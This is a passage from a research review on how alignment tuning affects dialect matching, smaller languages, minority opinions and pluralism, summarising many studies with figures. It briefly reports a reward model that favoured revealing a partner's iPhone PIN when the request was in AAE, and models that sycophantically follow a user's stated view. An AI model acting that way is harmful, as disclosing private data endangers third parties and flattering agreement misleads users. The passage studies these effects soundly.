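| Singlish | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AAE, constructed requests | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| AAE, real tweets | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

British spelling shows the clearest decline. With the transcript prompt, the base model scored 0.171 for matching British spelling, and this fell to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. The base model also scored higher than the SFT version with the other two prompts, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the fall.

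The model had less AAE matching to lose in tuning, because the base version matched it at only 0.022 when continuing a bare request. The tuned versions hardly matched it at all. Kou and colleagues conclude that the model mirrored dialect grammar only weakly before tuning. With the tweets, however, the base model's matching was higher, at 0.080 and 0.150 for two of the three prompts. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the constructed requests may understate how much the base model matches real AAE.

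In the transcript column, casting the base model as a helpful assistant reduced its matching of AAE to almost nothing, without any training. Pretraining text presumably contains few helpful assistants who write in AAE. Part of the standard-English default may therefore come from the assistant role, which the base model can already play and post-training makes permanent. Kou and colleagues ran the tweet test on four lineages with a public base model, and only one had a DPO version that matched AAE less than the base model did with every prompt.

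The effect of DPO is easier to isolate, because the chat template is the same before and after it. DPO reduced how much models matched informal style in all ten lineages and British spelling in nine. In 12 further model families, the final release matched informal style less than the base model did in all 12, and British spelling less in nine. Formal style was an exception, as OLMo 2 7B still matched formal requests at 0.141 after DPO.

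Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored no higher than 0.009 at matching AAE. But they scored between 0.116 and 0.502 at matching Nigerian Pidgin, well above any of the tuned open models. So a tuned model doesn't have to answer every low-prestige dialect in standard English, though it is hard to say why these chatbots differ from the open models without access to the companies' base models or training data.

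The AAE measure leaves out two of the dialect's best-known features, the missing *-s* in "who keep" and the missing *is* in "he tired", because the software used to detect them also flagged them in a large share of replies to standard requests. The measure mostly counts *ain't*, *y'all*, *finna*, multiple negation and the use of *done* to mark finished actions, so a model could use other AAE grammar without raising its score.

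### Asking for the dialect by name

Post-training has not deleted dialect features from three open models that Kou and colleagues tested. When told that the user wrote in African American English (AAE) and asked to reply in the same variety, the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 0.567 of the rate in authentic AAE text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.588 and Olmo 3 7B reached 0.411. The rates for Singlish were lower, at 0.25 to 0.39.

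Nobody knows whether post-training reduced this ability, because the base models don't follow instructions reliably enough to take the same test. A model can also use a dialect's features often without speaking it well. Kou and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2024), who found that models produced more stereotyping when asked to imitate a dialect.

Vaguer requests did not work nearly as well. The instruction "Match the user's style and register" raised the convergence ratio for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104, but for AAE only from 0.001 to 0.003. Telling the model that it was an assistant from the African American community raised the AAE ratio to 0.008. An AAE speaker who wants replies in AAE therefore has to name the dialect, which many users would not think to do.

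### What a training update favours

Since tuned models answer almost everyone in standard English, their replies can't show whether training treats all dialects alike. Kou and colleagues therefore measured how each stage of training changed the probability of two prepared replies with the same content. One matches the user ("who keep dragging you") and the other is standard ("who keeps dragging you"). For each reply they calculated the average change per token:

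*r*(request, reply) = [log *P*after(reply | request) − log *P*before(reply | request)] / number of tokens in the reply

Training that favours standard English in general will lower the matching reply relative to the standard one for every user. To find out whether the change depends on who is asking, they subtracted the same comparison for a user who writes in standard English:

matching bonus = [*r*(dialect request, matching reply) − *r*(dialect request, standard reply)] − [*r*(standard request, matching reply) − *r*(standard request, standard reply)]

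If DPO makes "who keep" less likely by the same amount for both users, the bonus is zero. If the drop is larger for the AAE user, the bonus is negative, which means training has specifically reduced the model's tendency to match that user.

The bonus for AAE was negative on nine of the ten lineages. In OLMo 2 7B it was −0.018 per token, which changes the relative odds of the two replies by a factor of about six over 100 tokens. The researchers detected no such penalty for British or Australian spelling on nine lineages.

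The exception for AAE was OLMo 2 32B, where DPO appeared to favour matching every variety, and Singlish most of all. In this model, DPO raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, and replies in Singlish or AAE were already unlikely. Kou and colleagues therefore adjusted for each matching reply's length and its probability before DPO. After that, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish on all ten lineages, by 0.009 to 0.047 per token.

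This result is suggestive, but weaker than "all ten" sounds. The researchers added the adjusted test after registering their analysis plan. The registered test gave results in the same direction on nine lineages, but they were clearly above zero on only two. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary. DPO might penalize a changed letter less than a changed verb, whatever the variety's prestige, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. Testing a grammatical feature of high-prestige British English would help. On six lineages, the bonus was also negative for informal standard English, which suggests that part of the effect comes from informality rather than dialect.

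The OLMo 2 7B base model already matched high-prestige varieties more than low-prestige ones, so post-training did not create this ranking either. In the model's replies, post-training narrowed the gap, because British spelling was more common to begin with and declined more.

### Reward models and AAE

Reward models, which score answers during RLHF, show a more direct bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 test prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into AAE. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model picked a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but picked the answer that revealed the PIN when the user asked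 in AAE.

All 17 models also scored standard answers higher than AAE versions of the same answers, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The preference for standard replies was similar whether the prompt was in AAE (0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations) or standard English (0.39 to 0.96). Most of this preference is a penalty on AAE regardless of the prompt's dialect, which the matching bonus subtracts out. The two studies therefore measure different biases, and a tuned model could have both.

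The results were much less clear when Mire and colleagues tested the models on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their translations. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Clumsy translation may explain part of the bias in the main test, since reviewers rated text from one of the two translation tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written test also has a weakness, because tweets without a prompt are unlike anything reward models normally score. There is good evidence that these models penalise AAE produced by software, but it is uncertain how much they penalise AAE written by people.

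A biased reward model also need not produce an equally biased assistant. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that the Starling reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup survey. But the assistant trained with it ranked countries much as its base model did. They suggest that the training prompts seldom raised the subject, so the reward model's preferences had little chance to affect the assistant. The same could apply to dialects. Kou and colleagues detected AAE or Singlish features in fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data they examined, and many of those detections were false positives.

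Preference training seems to leave models' attitudes to dialect speakers mostly unchanged. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tweets in African American English and standard English, followed by words such as "He is", and compared the probabilities the models gave to various personality traits. They then trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods. None changed the overall pattern of trait probabilities much, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand made it harder to change. The study measured prejudice rather than the ability to use a dialect, but it also suggests that the ranking of dialects comes from pretraining.

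### Arabic

Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic as a second language. The dialects differ a great deal, and linguists have compared the distance between Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that between Spanish and Romanian. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries. The models included base and tuned versions of Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+ and of Llama 3.1 8B.

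Their main score multiplies two estimates from automatic classifiers: how dialectal a reply is, as opposed to standard, and the probability that it comes from the right country. Before scoring, they removed text copied from the prompt, because base models often repeat it.

When the prompts were in dialect, the base version of Command-R+ and both versions of Llama 3.1 did best, followed by the base version of Command-R. The tuned Command models and GPT-4o did worse. Tuning therefore reduced the use of dialect in both Command models and made little difference in Llama 3.1. The effect varies by model, as it did for factual recall, where Gemma 3 lost a lot and Gemma 2 almost nothing. Even the best models rarely scored above 50%, and when they failed, they usually replied in standard Arabic rather than another dialect.

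Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic also rated 50 answers per model. They found that the tuned models were fluent and did what users asked, but mostly answered in the wrong variety of Arabic. The Command-R+ base model used the right dialect more often, partly because it repeated the prompt. But its Arabic was less fluent and it often failed to do what the user wanted, so it would not have been the better assistant for most users.

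These ratings are the best evidence that the tuned models understood dialect better than they produced it. Robinson and colleagues also cite higher translation scores from dialect into English than in the other direction. That comparison is weaker evidence because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a scoring program can mark down a correct translation into dialect for spelling a word differently.

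Asking for a dialect by name worked less well for Arabic than for AAE. When the request was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half the dialects. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic. But adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Command-R+'s scores in every kind of text they tested. The model could produce the dialect, though an ordinary user would be unlikely to supply five examples.

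More recent models understand the dialects very well. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 short conversations in standard Arabic and in the dialects of 13 countries, and asked models to pick the culturally appropriate next line from three options. GPT-5 scored 94.3% in standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.2% and 93.9%. Most smaller models did worse in dialect. SILMA 9B, an Arabic specialist, fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, and Gemma 2 9B from 67.1% to 60.9%. The study tested only tuned models, so it can't show what tuning changed. The results do suggest that strong models no longer have much trouble understanding dialect in a multiple-choice test, so a loss is more likely to appear when models have to produce dialect.

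### Unequal gains in understanding English dialects

Tuning can also improve results for everyone while helping speakers of some dialects less than others. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word, and asked them to name the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Base Mistral 7B got about 8% right for each group. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of supervised fine-tuning added.

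| | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

The preference training that followed changed much less. Ryan and colleagues conclude that alignment widened the gap between dialects from about 1 point to as much as 17 points.

The tuned models worked better for American players, but fine-tuning may not have created the whole difference. When a base model fails the game more than 90% of the time, its scores can't show much about which dialect it handles best. It may already have been better at American English, with the gap becoming visible only after tuning had trained it to play. Testing base models on a task they can do well, such as predicting the next word in each dialect, would help to separate these explanations. Either way, absolute performance did not fall for any dialect.

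### Smaller languages

Ryan and colleagues also tested nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, on two reading tests: a multiple-choice test with four options, and one where the model had to produce the answer from a passage. They compared four assistants built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with their base models. On the multiple-choice test, scores rose in most languages and fell significantly in none. On the second test, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

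The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning data. Tülu 2's developers intended to make an English assistant, but about 13% of its SFT examples were in other languages, mainly because users had shared conversations in those languages. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. The Bengali results also fit this explanation. All four assistants got 0.8 to 12.7 percentage points worse at answering in Bengali, and Ryan and colleagues found only 71 Bengali examples among Tülu 2's 1.3 million and none in Zephyr's data. The finished models differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't prove that the lack of Bengali data caused the decline.

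It is also unclear what the models lost in Bengali. If they had stopped understanding the language, their multiple-choice scores should have fallen too, unless they were already guessing on that test. They may instead have become worse at giving short Bengali answers in the form the other test expected. Both tests supply the passage that contains the answer, so neither can show whether tuning removed knowledge the models had learned from Bengali text.

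Reinforcement learning also produces general but unequal gains across languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles with checkable answers, using one of 11 languages at a time. Training in any language improved average performance on the same kinds of puzzle in all the others. English-only training raised scores by 25.9 percentage points in English, but by 18.9 in Telugu and 17.3 in Swahili. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points. Developers who train only in English therefore improve a model's Swahili scores but widen the gap between them and its English scores.

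Dobler and colleagues report that some combinations of model and training language caused severe declines on other tasks in other languages, even while scores rose elsewhere. A developer who tested only the training language would miss these declines.

Some apparent losses in smaller languages come from the language a model reasons in. Dobler and colleagues trained some versions to reason in English and others to reason in the language of the question. The versions that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German. When earlier researchers forced models to reason in the user's language with little or no training in it, accuracy fell by 10 points or more. Much of that drop probably happened because the models had not been trained enough to reason in those languages,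 rather than because they couldn't solve the problems.

The same study suggests that ordinary post-training narrows the range of languages a model reasons in by default. Dobler and colleagues could reward reasoning in a given language only if the starting model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its attempts. The Qwen3 base models consistently met this threshold. Most of the tuned Qwen3 models met it only in Chinese, and the 8-billion-parameter version only in Chinese, German and Russian. The base models sometimes reasoned in languages such as Thai or Swahili, but Qwen's post-training seems to have nearly eliminated this. The tuned models may nonetheless solve more problems posed in those languages.

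### Should a model answer in dialect?

A low convergence ratio is not necessarily a fault. Kou and colleagues say that a dialect's speakers should decide whether and when a model replies in it, and Mire and colleagues also want AAE speakers to have the power to decide how models use their dialect. Speakers' preferences are not obvious in advance. Sandoval and colleagues (2025, cited by Kou and colleagues) found that Black American participants preferred mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to AAE in informal ones. Finch and colleagues (2025, cited by Mire and colleagues) found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

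Training models to use more dialect also has risks. A model that uses too many dialect features can sound like a caricature. Kou and colleagues saw this problem when they added training examples that rewarded dialect replies, although a version calibrated to how often the user used those features reduced it. Mire and colleagues worry that models that understand AAE better could make it easier to monitor people who speak it.

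The case for replying in dialect is stronger for Arabic than for AAE. Robinson and colleagues note that many people with less schooling are not proficient in standard Arabic, so a reply in the standard language may exclude them altogether. AAE speakers can nearly always read a standard reply, so the objection to it is more about respect and choice. Speakers of either can choose dialect only if the model switches when asked and then keeps to it. The Arabic results show that this could take 14 attempts in 2024.

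## What happens to minority opinions?

Tuned models express a narrower range of opinions than their base models. In the fullest comparison so far, base models matched the real spread of American opinion more closely when answering as individual members of the public, but tuned models were generally better at stating what share of the public holds each view. Tuning therefore seems to remove minority opinions from a model's default answers while leaving much of its knowledge of them accessible. Most of this evidence concerns large groups such as Republicans and Protestants, so the effect on opinions that very few people hold is less clear.

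### Three ways to represent disagreement

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces the results of a Pew Research Center poll that asked people how much priority the US federal government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54% called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% said the government should not do it.

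*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could fairly represent this kind of disagreement. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answers have the same distribution as a population's. If people asked it the education question 100 times, about four answers would oppose the extra spending. Under *Overton pluralism*, each answer sets out every reasonable view, so the 4% view would appear every time, next to the other three. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people consider acceptable in public debate.) Under *steerable pluralism*, the model faithfully takes whichever view the user requests, so someone who wants the case against the spending can get it.

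The first two forms concern a model's default answers, and the third concerns the answers it can be steered to give. Training could easily weaken one form and strengthen another, so a claim that tuning "reduces pluralism" means little unless the form is specified.

Overton pluralism also has a limit, because it would not protect the smallest minorities when there is little evidence for their views. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

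Distributional pluralism has a different weakness, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with two groups of equal size. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other support a policy, and a model reverses the two figures. The model matches the overall population's 50% support exactly, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A good match with national opinion therefore doesn't guarantee that a model represents any minority correctly.

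### The first surveys of models

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They found that the models' opinions did not match those of the American public, and that training on human feedback seemed to make the mismatch worse. This training also moved the models towards the opinions of more liberal, educated and wealthy people.

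Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* and found a bias towards Western opinions. Asking a model to answer as people from a particular country could produce harmful stereotypes, which suggests that such prompting does not fully correct the bias.

The first study relied on the probability that the model gives to each option letter as its first token. This is a known flaw, because models tend to favour certain letters or positions whatever the options say. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that a tuned model's first-token probabilities often disagree with its full written answers. Later studies of simulated opinion conflicted. Some reported a promising match to survey data, while others reported that models gave nearly the same answers whichever person they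 were told to simulate.

### Answering as a person or describing the public

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that researchers had been confusing two tasks. In *emulation*, the model answers many times as one member of the public, and the researcher adds up the answers. In *estimation*, the model directly states what percentage of people would choose each option.

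Three pairs of base and tuned models answered 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript that stopped just before the participant's reply. To specify a group, the researchers added an earlier line in which the participant states an attribute, such as "I am a Democrat." They instead instructed the tuned models to reply as a survey participant with that attribute. Every model answered each question 100 times in its own words, and another language model matched the replies to Pew's four options. Its matches agreed with a human expert's on 74% of 200 test cases.

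Grief-Albert and colleagues used two measures of error. *Total variation distance* is the share of a model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the public. *Wasserstein distance* also counts how many places each answer has to move. Suppose a model always replies "a top priority" to the education question. About 46% of its answers would have to move, so its total variation distance is 0.46. About 34% would move one place, 8% two places and 4% three places, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.34 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.62. A model that spread its answers evenly over the four options would have a lower total variation distance (0.38) but a higher Wasserstein distance (0.88).

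The table gives the average Wasserstein distances over the seven conditions. Lower is better, and an even spread of answers scores 0.582.

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

In every pair, the base model emulated every group better than the tuned model did, on both measures. Two of the three tuned models did worse than an even spread. Their main problem was repetition. Measured by shared two-word phrases, a tuned model's answers to a question were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as its base model's, even though the researchers sampled the tuned models at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely.

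The tuned models estimated better than their base versions in two of the three pairs and about equally well in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, did best, at 0.267.

### Exaggerated groups

The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. If 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans held some view, the 30-point gap would become about 21 points in a typical base model and about 60 in a typical tuned model. The base models more accurately reflected which groups differ most. Their distances between groups had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

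A model could produce much of this exaggeration just by repeating the same answer for each group. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. A model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. It leaves out the dissenters within each group, such as Republicans who want higher taxes on the rich. Users who ask a tuned model for "a Republican view" may well get recognisably Republican answers, but those answers are too often the same.

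Very conservative people fared worst in two of the three pairs. Tuning raised Qwen's total variation distance from 0.284 to 0.597 for the very conservative, but only from 0.273 to 0.400 for the very liberal. The increase was larger for the very conservative than for the very liberal in all three pairs. Republicans and Democrats showed no such consistent difference, so the effect may be limited to views further from the centre. Three pairs of models and one survey are too little evidence to be confident about this.

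Overconfidence explains only part of why tuned models match public opinion so poorly. Jo tested a small tuned Llama on Pew questions and found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from the public's answers. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the correct distribution in advance, still left 0.11. Raising the temperature flattens a distribution but does not change the order of the answers, so some of the remaining error probably comes from ranking them wrongly. Jo did not compare the model with its base version, so tuning may or may not be the cause.

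### Knowing a view without voicing it

The tuned Olmo 3 32B had an error of 0.347 when it described public opinion and 0.643 when it spoke as members of the public. Because both results come from the same weights, the model must encode a good deal of information about how common different opinions are, even though it doesn't express them in those proportions. It looks more like tuning suppressed this knowledge than deleted it.

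The estimation prompt weakens that conclusion because it listed the four options, so the model only had to weigh opinions it was given. This is closer to recognition than to recall. A model could correctly estimate that 4% of people oppose more education spending and still be unable to explain their reasons well.

The tuned models' advantage at estimation also did not extend reliably to people far from the political centre. For very conservative respondents, all three tuned models were less accurate than their base models when measured by total variation distance, slightly so for Olmo 3 32B (0.215 against 0.210) and much more so for Olmo 3 7B (0.370 against 0.268). Two of the three tuned models did better than their base models on Wasserstein distance, so it isn't clear that tuning damaged this knowledge in general. But tuning apparently made the smallest model better at describing the average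 American and worse at describing the very conservative and the very liberal.

### How good are the base models?

The base models were better at emulation than the tuned ones, but still not good at it. On total variation distance, they beat an even spread of answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and all three base models did worse than it for Republicans and for the very conservative. They beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, because their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones.

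The prompts could explain part of the difference between base and tuned models. An interview transcript encourages casual, varied speech, while an instruction to simulate a participant may produce a stereotype. The judge also discarded between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers as unusable. Still, Grief-Albert and colleagues got the same ranking from first-token probabilities, where the base version of Qwen3 did better at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. That method has different flaws, and it would be surprising if both sets favoured base models.

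A more serious limitation is that the study can't show much about small minorities. All of its groups contain millions of people, and its measures barely change when a rare opinion disappears. If a model never gave the 4% answer on education and gave the neighbouring answer instead, both distances would change by at most 0.04. Even with a perfectly representative model, a sample of 100 answers would miss an opinion held by 1% of people about 37% of the time. To study such opinions, researchers would need to collect far more samples and measure rare opinions separately.

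### One long answer instead of many short ones

A user can see as many views as before even if a model's answers vary less from one to the next. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a base model spreads views over several answers, while tuning gathers them into one. Asked four times about a contested subject, a base model might answer yes once, answer no twice, and print a useless block of code once. The tuned model would give the same long answer every time, with the case for yes and the case for no. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model loses distributional pluralism and gains Overton pluralism.

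Lake and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They asked both models 434 contested yes-or-no questions and sampled five answers to each. The chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's, and the vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the base model. They then used GPT-4 to classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's were "both".

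They also used 50 open-ended questions to look for useful content that tuning had removed. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. When the chat model left out much of a base answer, that base answer tended to be unhelpful, and the chat model usually covered the helpful ones.

Poor emulation does not necessarily mean harm, since few people ask a chatbot to speak as one random American. Someone who asks an ordinary question about education spending may learn more about minority views from the tuned model. A base model that matched the public would give the view held by 4% of the public in about one answer in 25, whereas a tuned model that covers all the main positions would include it every time.

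The experiment is much weaker evidence about rare views. With five answers to each of 50 questions, a type of view that the base model voices 5% of the time would appear in only about a dozen of the 250 answers, too few to affect the overall pattern. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, and its training might lead it to rate a blunt or unpopular opinion as unhelpful. The yes-or-no questions also allow only two sides, so an answer can count as covering "both" while leaving out every other position.

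Lake and colleagues explicitly set aside differences of opinion between social groups and warn against assuming that models will handle diverse views well in other settings. In a second experiment, they showed that the base model could closely imitate the chat model if its prompt included example answers and a summary of what to say. This is evidence that tuning added little, but to show that it also removed little, they would need to get the base model's rarer answers out of the chat model.

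### How many views fit in one answer?

If tuned models gather many views into one answer, people with different opinions should all feel that the answer represents them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,208 Americans, using 60 questions on politics, family, religion and other subjects. For each of three questions, a participant wrote a short opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight tuned models represented their perspective, and then voted on other participants' opinions.

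The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4:

coverage = number of groups that rate the answer 4 or higher on average / total number of groups

Adjusted for question difficulty, average coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17. Lake and colleagues are therefore partly right, since tuned models do represent more than one view at a time, but the models miss about 60% of the views. Even if each group could choose whichever of the eight models suited it best, coverage would only reach 0.69.

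The models' answers did not simply reflect the majority's views. Weighted by group size, the average score was 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 an answer would get by satisfying only the largest group. Larger groups gave somewhat higher ratings, but the correlation between group size and rating was only 0.25.

The results on gun control suggest that the ratings measure more than whether an answer mentions a view. Participants fell into six groups, the largest of which (61%) wanted stricter laws. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied that group and one other, while the other seven models satisfied none. It is unlikely that all seven left out the case for stricter laws. More likely, people who see their view fairly described as one of several do not feel that the answer represents their perspective. If so, the test gives low scores to the kind of balanced answer that Overton pluralism requires.

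Some groups are also too small to count as viewpoints in any useful sense. About 60 people answered each question, and the method sorted them into as many as 19 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 on diversity programmes by satisfying one group out of four, and that group's weight of 0.017 means it had a single member. The unweighted score counts this person's view as much as one that half the participants share. This makes the score sensitive to rare opinions, which is valuable, but also to individual quirks.

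A larger problem is that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show that tuned models leave many people feeling unrepresented, but not whether tuning is responsible. A useful test would have the same participants rate one tuned answer and a set of, say, 20 base-model answers. If Lake and colleagues are right, participants would rate the single answer about as highly as the set.

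### Variety across many answers

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) tested distributional pluralism outside politics by comparing human book reviews from Goodreads with reviews by five tuned models. The researchers grouped sentences from the human reviews that made roughly the same point about a book, then checked how many of those points the models raised in 100 reviews per book.

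With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 mini made 41% of the points and Gemini 2.5 made 72%. When the researchers gave the models a different persona for each review, these figures rose to 66% and 98%. The personas therefore brought out many unusual points, but rarer points still appeared less often than in human reviews.

Majer and colleagues then sorted whole reviews into five types by the points they combine. The human reviews they had held back covered 98% of the types, while the models covered between 29% and 52%, depending on the model and prompt. Gemini with personas covered only 34%. A model can apparently mention almost everything that human reviewers mention and still write far fewer types of review.

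They estimate that the training text for OLMo 2, one of the model families they tested, contained roughly 150,000 Goodreads reviews, so at least that family was trained on a wide range of human reviews. But this study tested no base models either, and pretraining could have caused some of the narrowing. The same is true of *POW* (2025), which used indirect tasks to map the political positions that various models are willing to express. Most of them rarely voiced views on the authoritarian left or the liberal right (economically right-wing but socially liberal), and the results don't show whether they were unable or unwilling to do so.

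### The case for a neutral default

Developers may want a model to stop voicing opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. When Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to explain "both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Meta presented this as a correction to the leftward lean of earlier models. On this view, a tuned model that no longer answers like a random member of the public is working as intended.

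In ordinary conversation, there is a strong argument for answers that set out the main positions. Distributional pluralism is only visible across many answers, and most people ask a question once. If a model matched the public on education spending, one user in 25 would hear that the government should not increase it, and the others would not learn that anyone thinks so. An answer that sets out the main positions gives every user the same information, and it avoids using a product with millions of users to promote one side. Sorensen and colleagues add that considering several judgements encourages people to deliberate instead of reacting on impulse.

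The argument is weaker when someone uses many outputs together. A novelist who asks for 50 characters, or a company that tests an advertisement on simulated customers, needs variety. A neutral summary of opinion is useless for this, and 50 copies of the most typical Republican would be misleading. Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend base models for such work, but also want researchers to check the results against real people.

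### The case against it

Critics of neutrality argue that a model cannot present "both sides" without first deciding what the sides are. Participants in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study fell into an average of about seven groups on questions of personal values and nearly ten on political ones. Some of these groups are really just individuals, but presenting two sides would still leave out many views. A model can also seem neutral because it gives a vague centrist answer that omits minority views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Fisher and colleagues (2025), who argue that true political neutrality is impossible and not always desirable.

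Neutrality might well reduce coverage, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant, and found that models which seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views (*r* = −0.41). But the comparison included only seven models and 15 questions. With seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the two were unrelated. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had trained to be more even-handed, also scored lower on coverage than Llama 3.3 (0.384 against 0.397), but the difference is far too small to matter.

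A better-supported objection is that models become less neutral once a user reveals a belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims after such a disclosure. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this defeats the purpose of pluralism. A model that agrees with everyone will look diverse across all its conversations, but each user sees only their own view, so people in the majority and the minority never encounter each other's arguments.

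Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to make disagreement visible, and to change position only when the user gives a reason. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user's stated view and seldom revised their answers for principled reasons. They object more to how models behave under pressure than to neutrality as an aim. A model that kept presenting several views after the user had taken a side would satisfy both them and supporters of neutrality fairly well.

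Finally, a model that is neutral in conversation may not be neutral in other roles. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models as answerers, debaters and judges on questions without a consensus. As answerers they gave balanced responses, and as debaters they argued for opposing positions when told to, which is further evidence that models can still express views missing from their default answers. But as judges they often took definite stances, such as favouring vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons. A teacher who used such a model to mark essays on vegetarianism could not assume from its balanced answers that it would mark even-handedly.

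## What happens to minority cultures and niche traditions?

There is little evidence that alignment fine-tuning removes much knowledge of minority cultures, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. Most studies of culture in language models use only tuned models, so they can't show whether a model lost knowledge during tuning or never learned it in pretraining. The few before-and-after comparisons suggest that instruction tuning removes little local knowledge. Training a model on cultural survey data makes its answers much more uniform, and training it for a particular country often fails to teach it about that country.

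### Knowing a custom and answering like its followers

A model may correctly state that Jewish mourners traditionally sit shiva for seven days, yet suggest only a therapist when a Jewish user asks how to cope with a parent's death. Many Jews would answer that question differently. Researchers need open-ended questions to detect this gap, because a quiz tests only whether the model can recall the tradition.

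The most direct evidence on knowledge concerns the Basque Country. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports results on BertaQA, a multiple-choice trivia test with separate questions on Basque and worldwide subjects. The table gives accuracy in English for two base models, one with extra pretraining on Basque text.

| | Basque subjects | Worldwide subjects |
|---|---|---|
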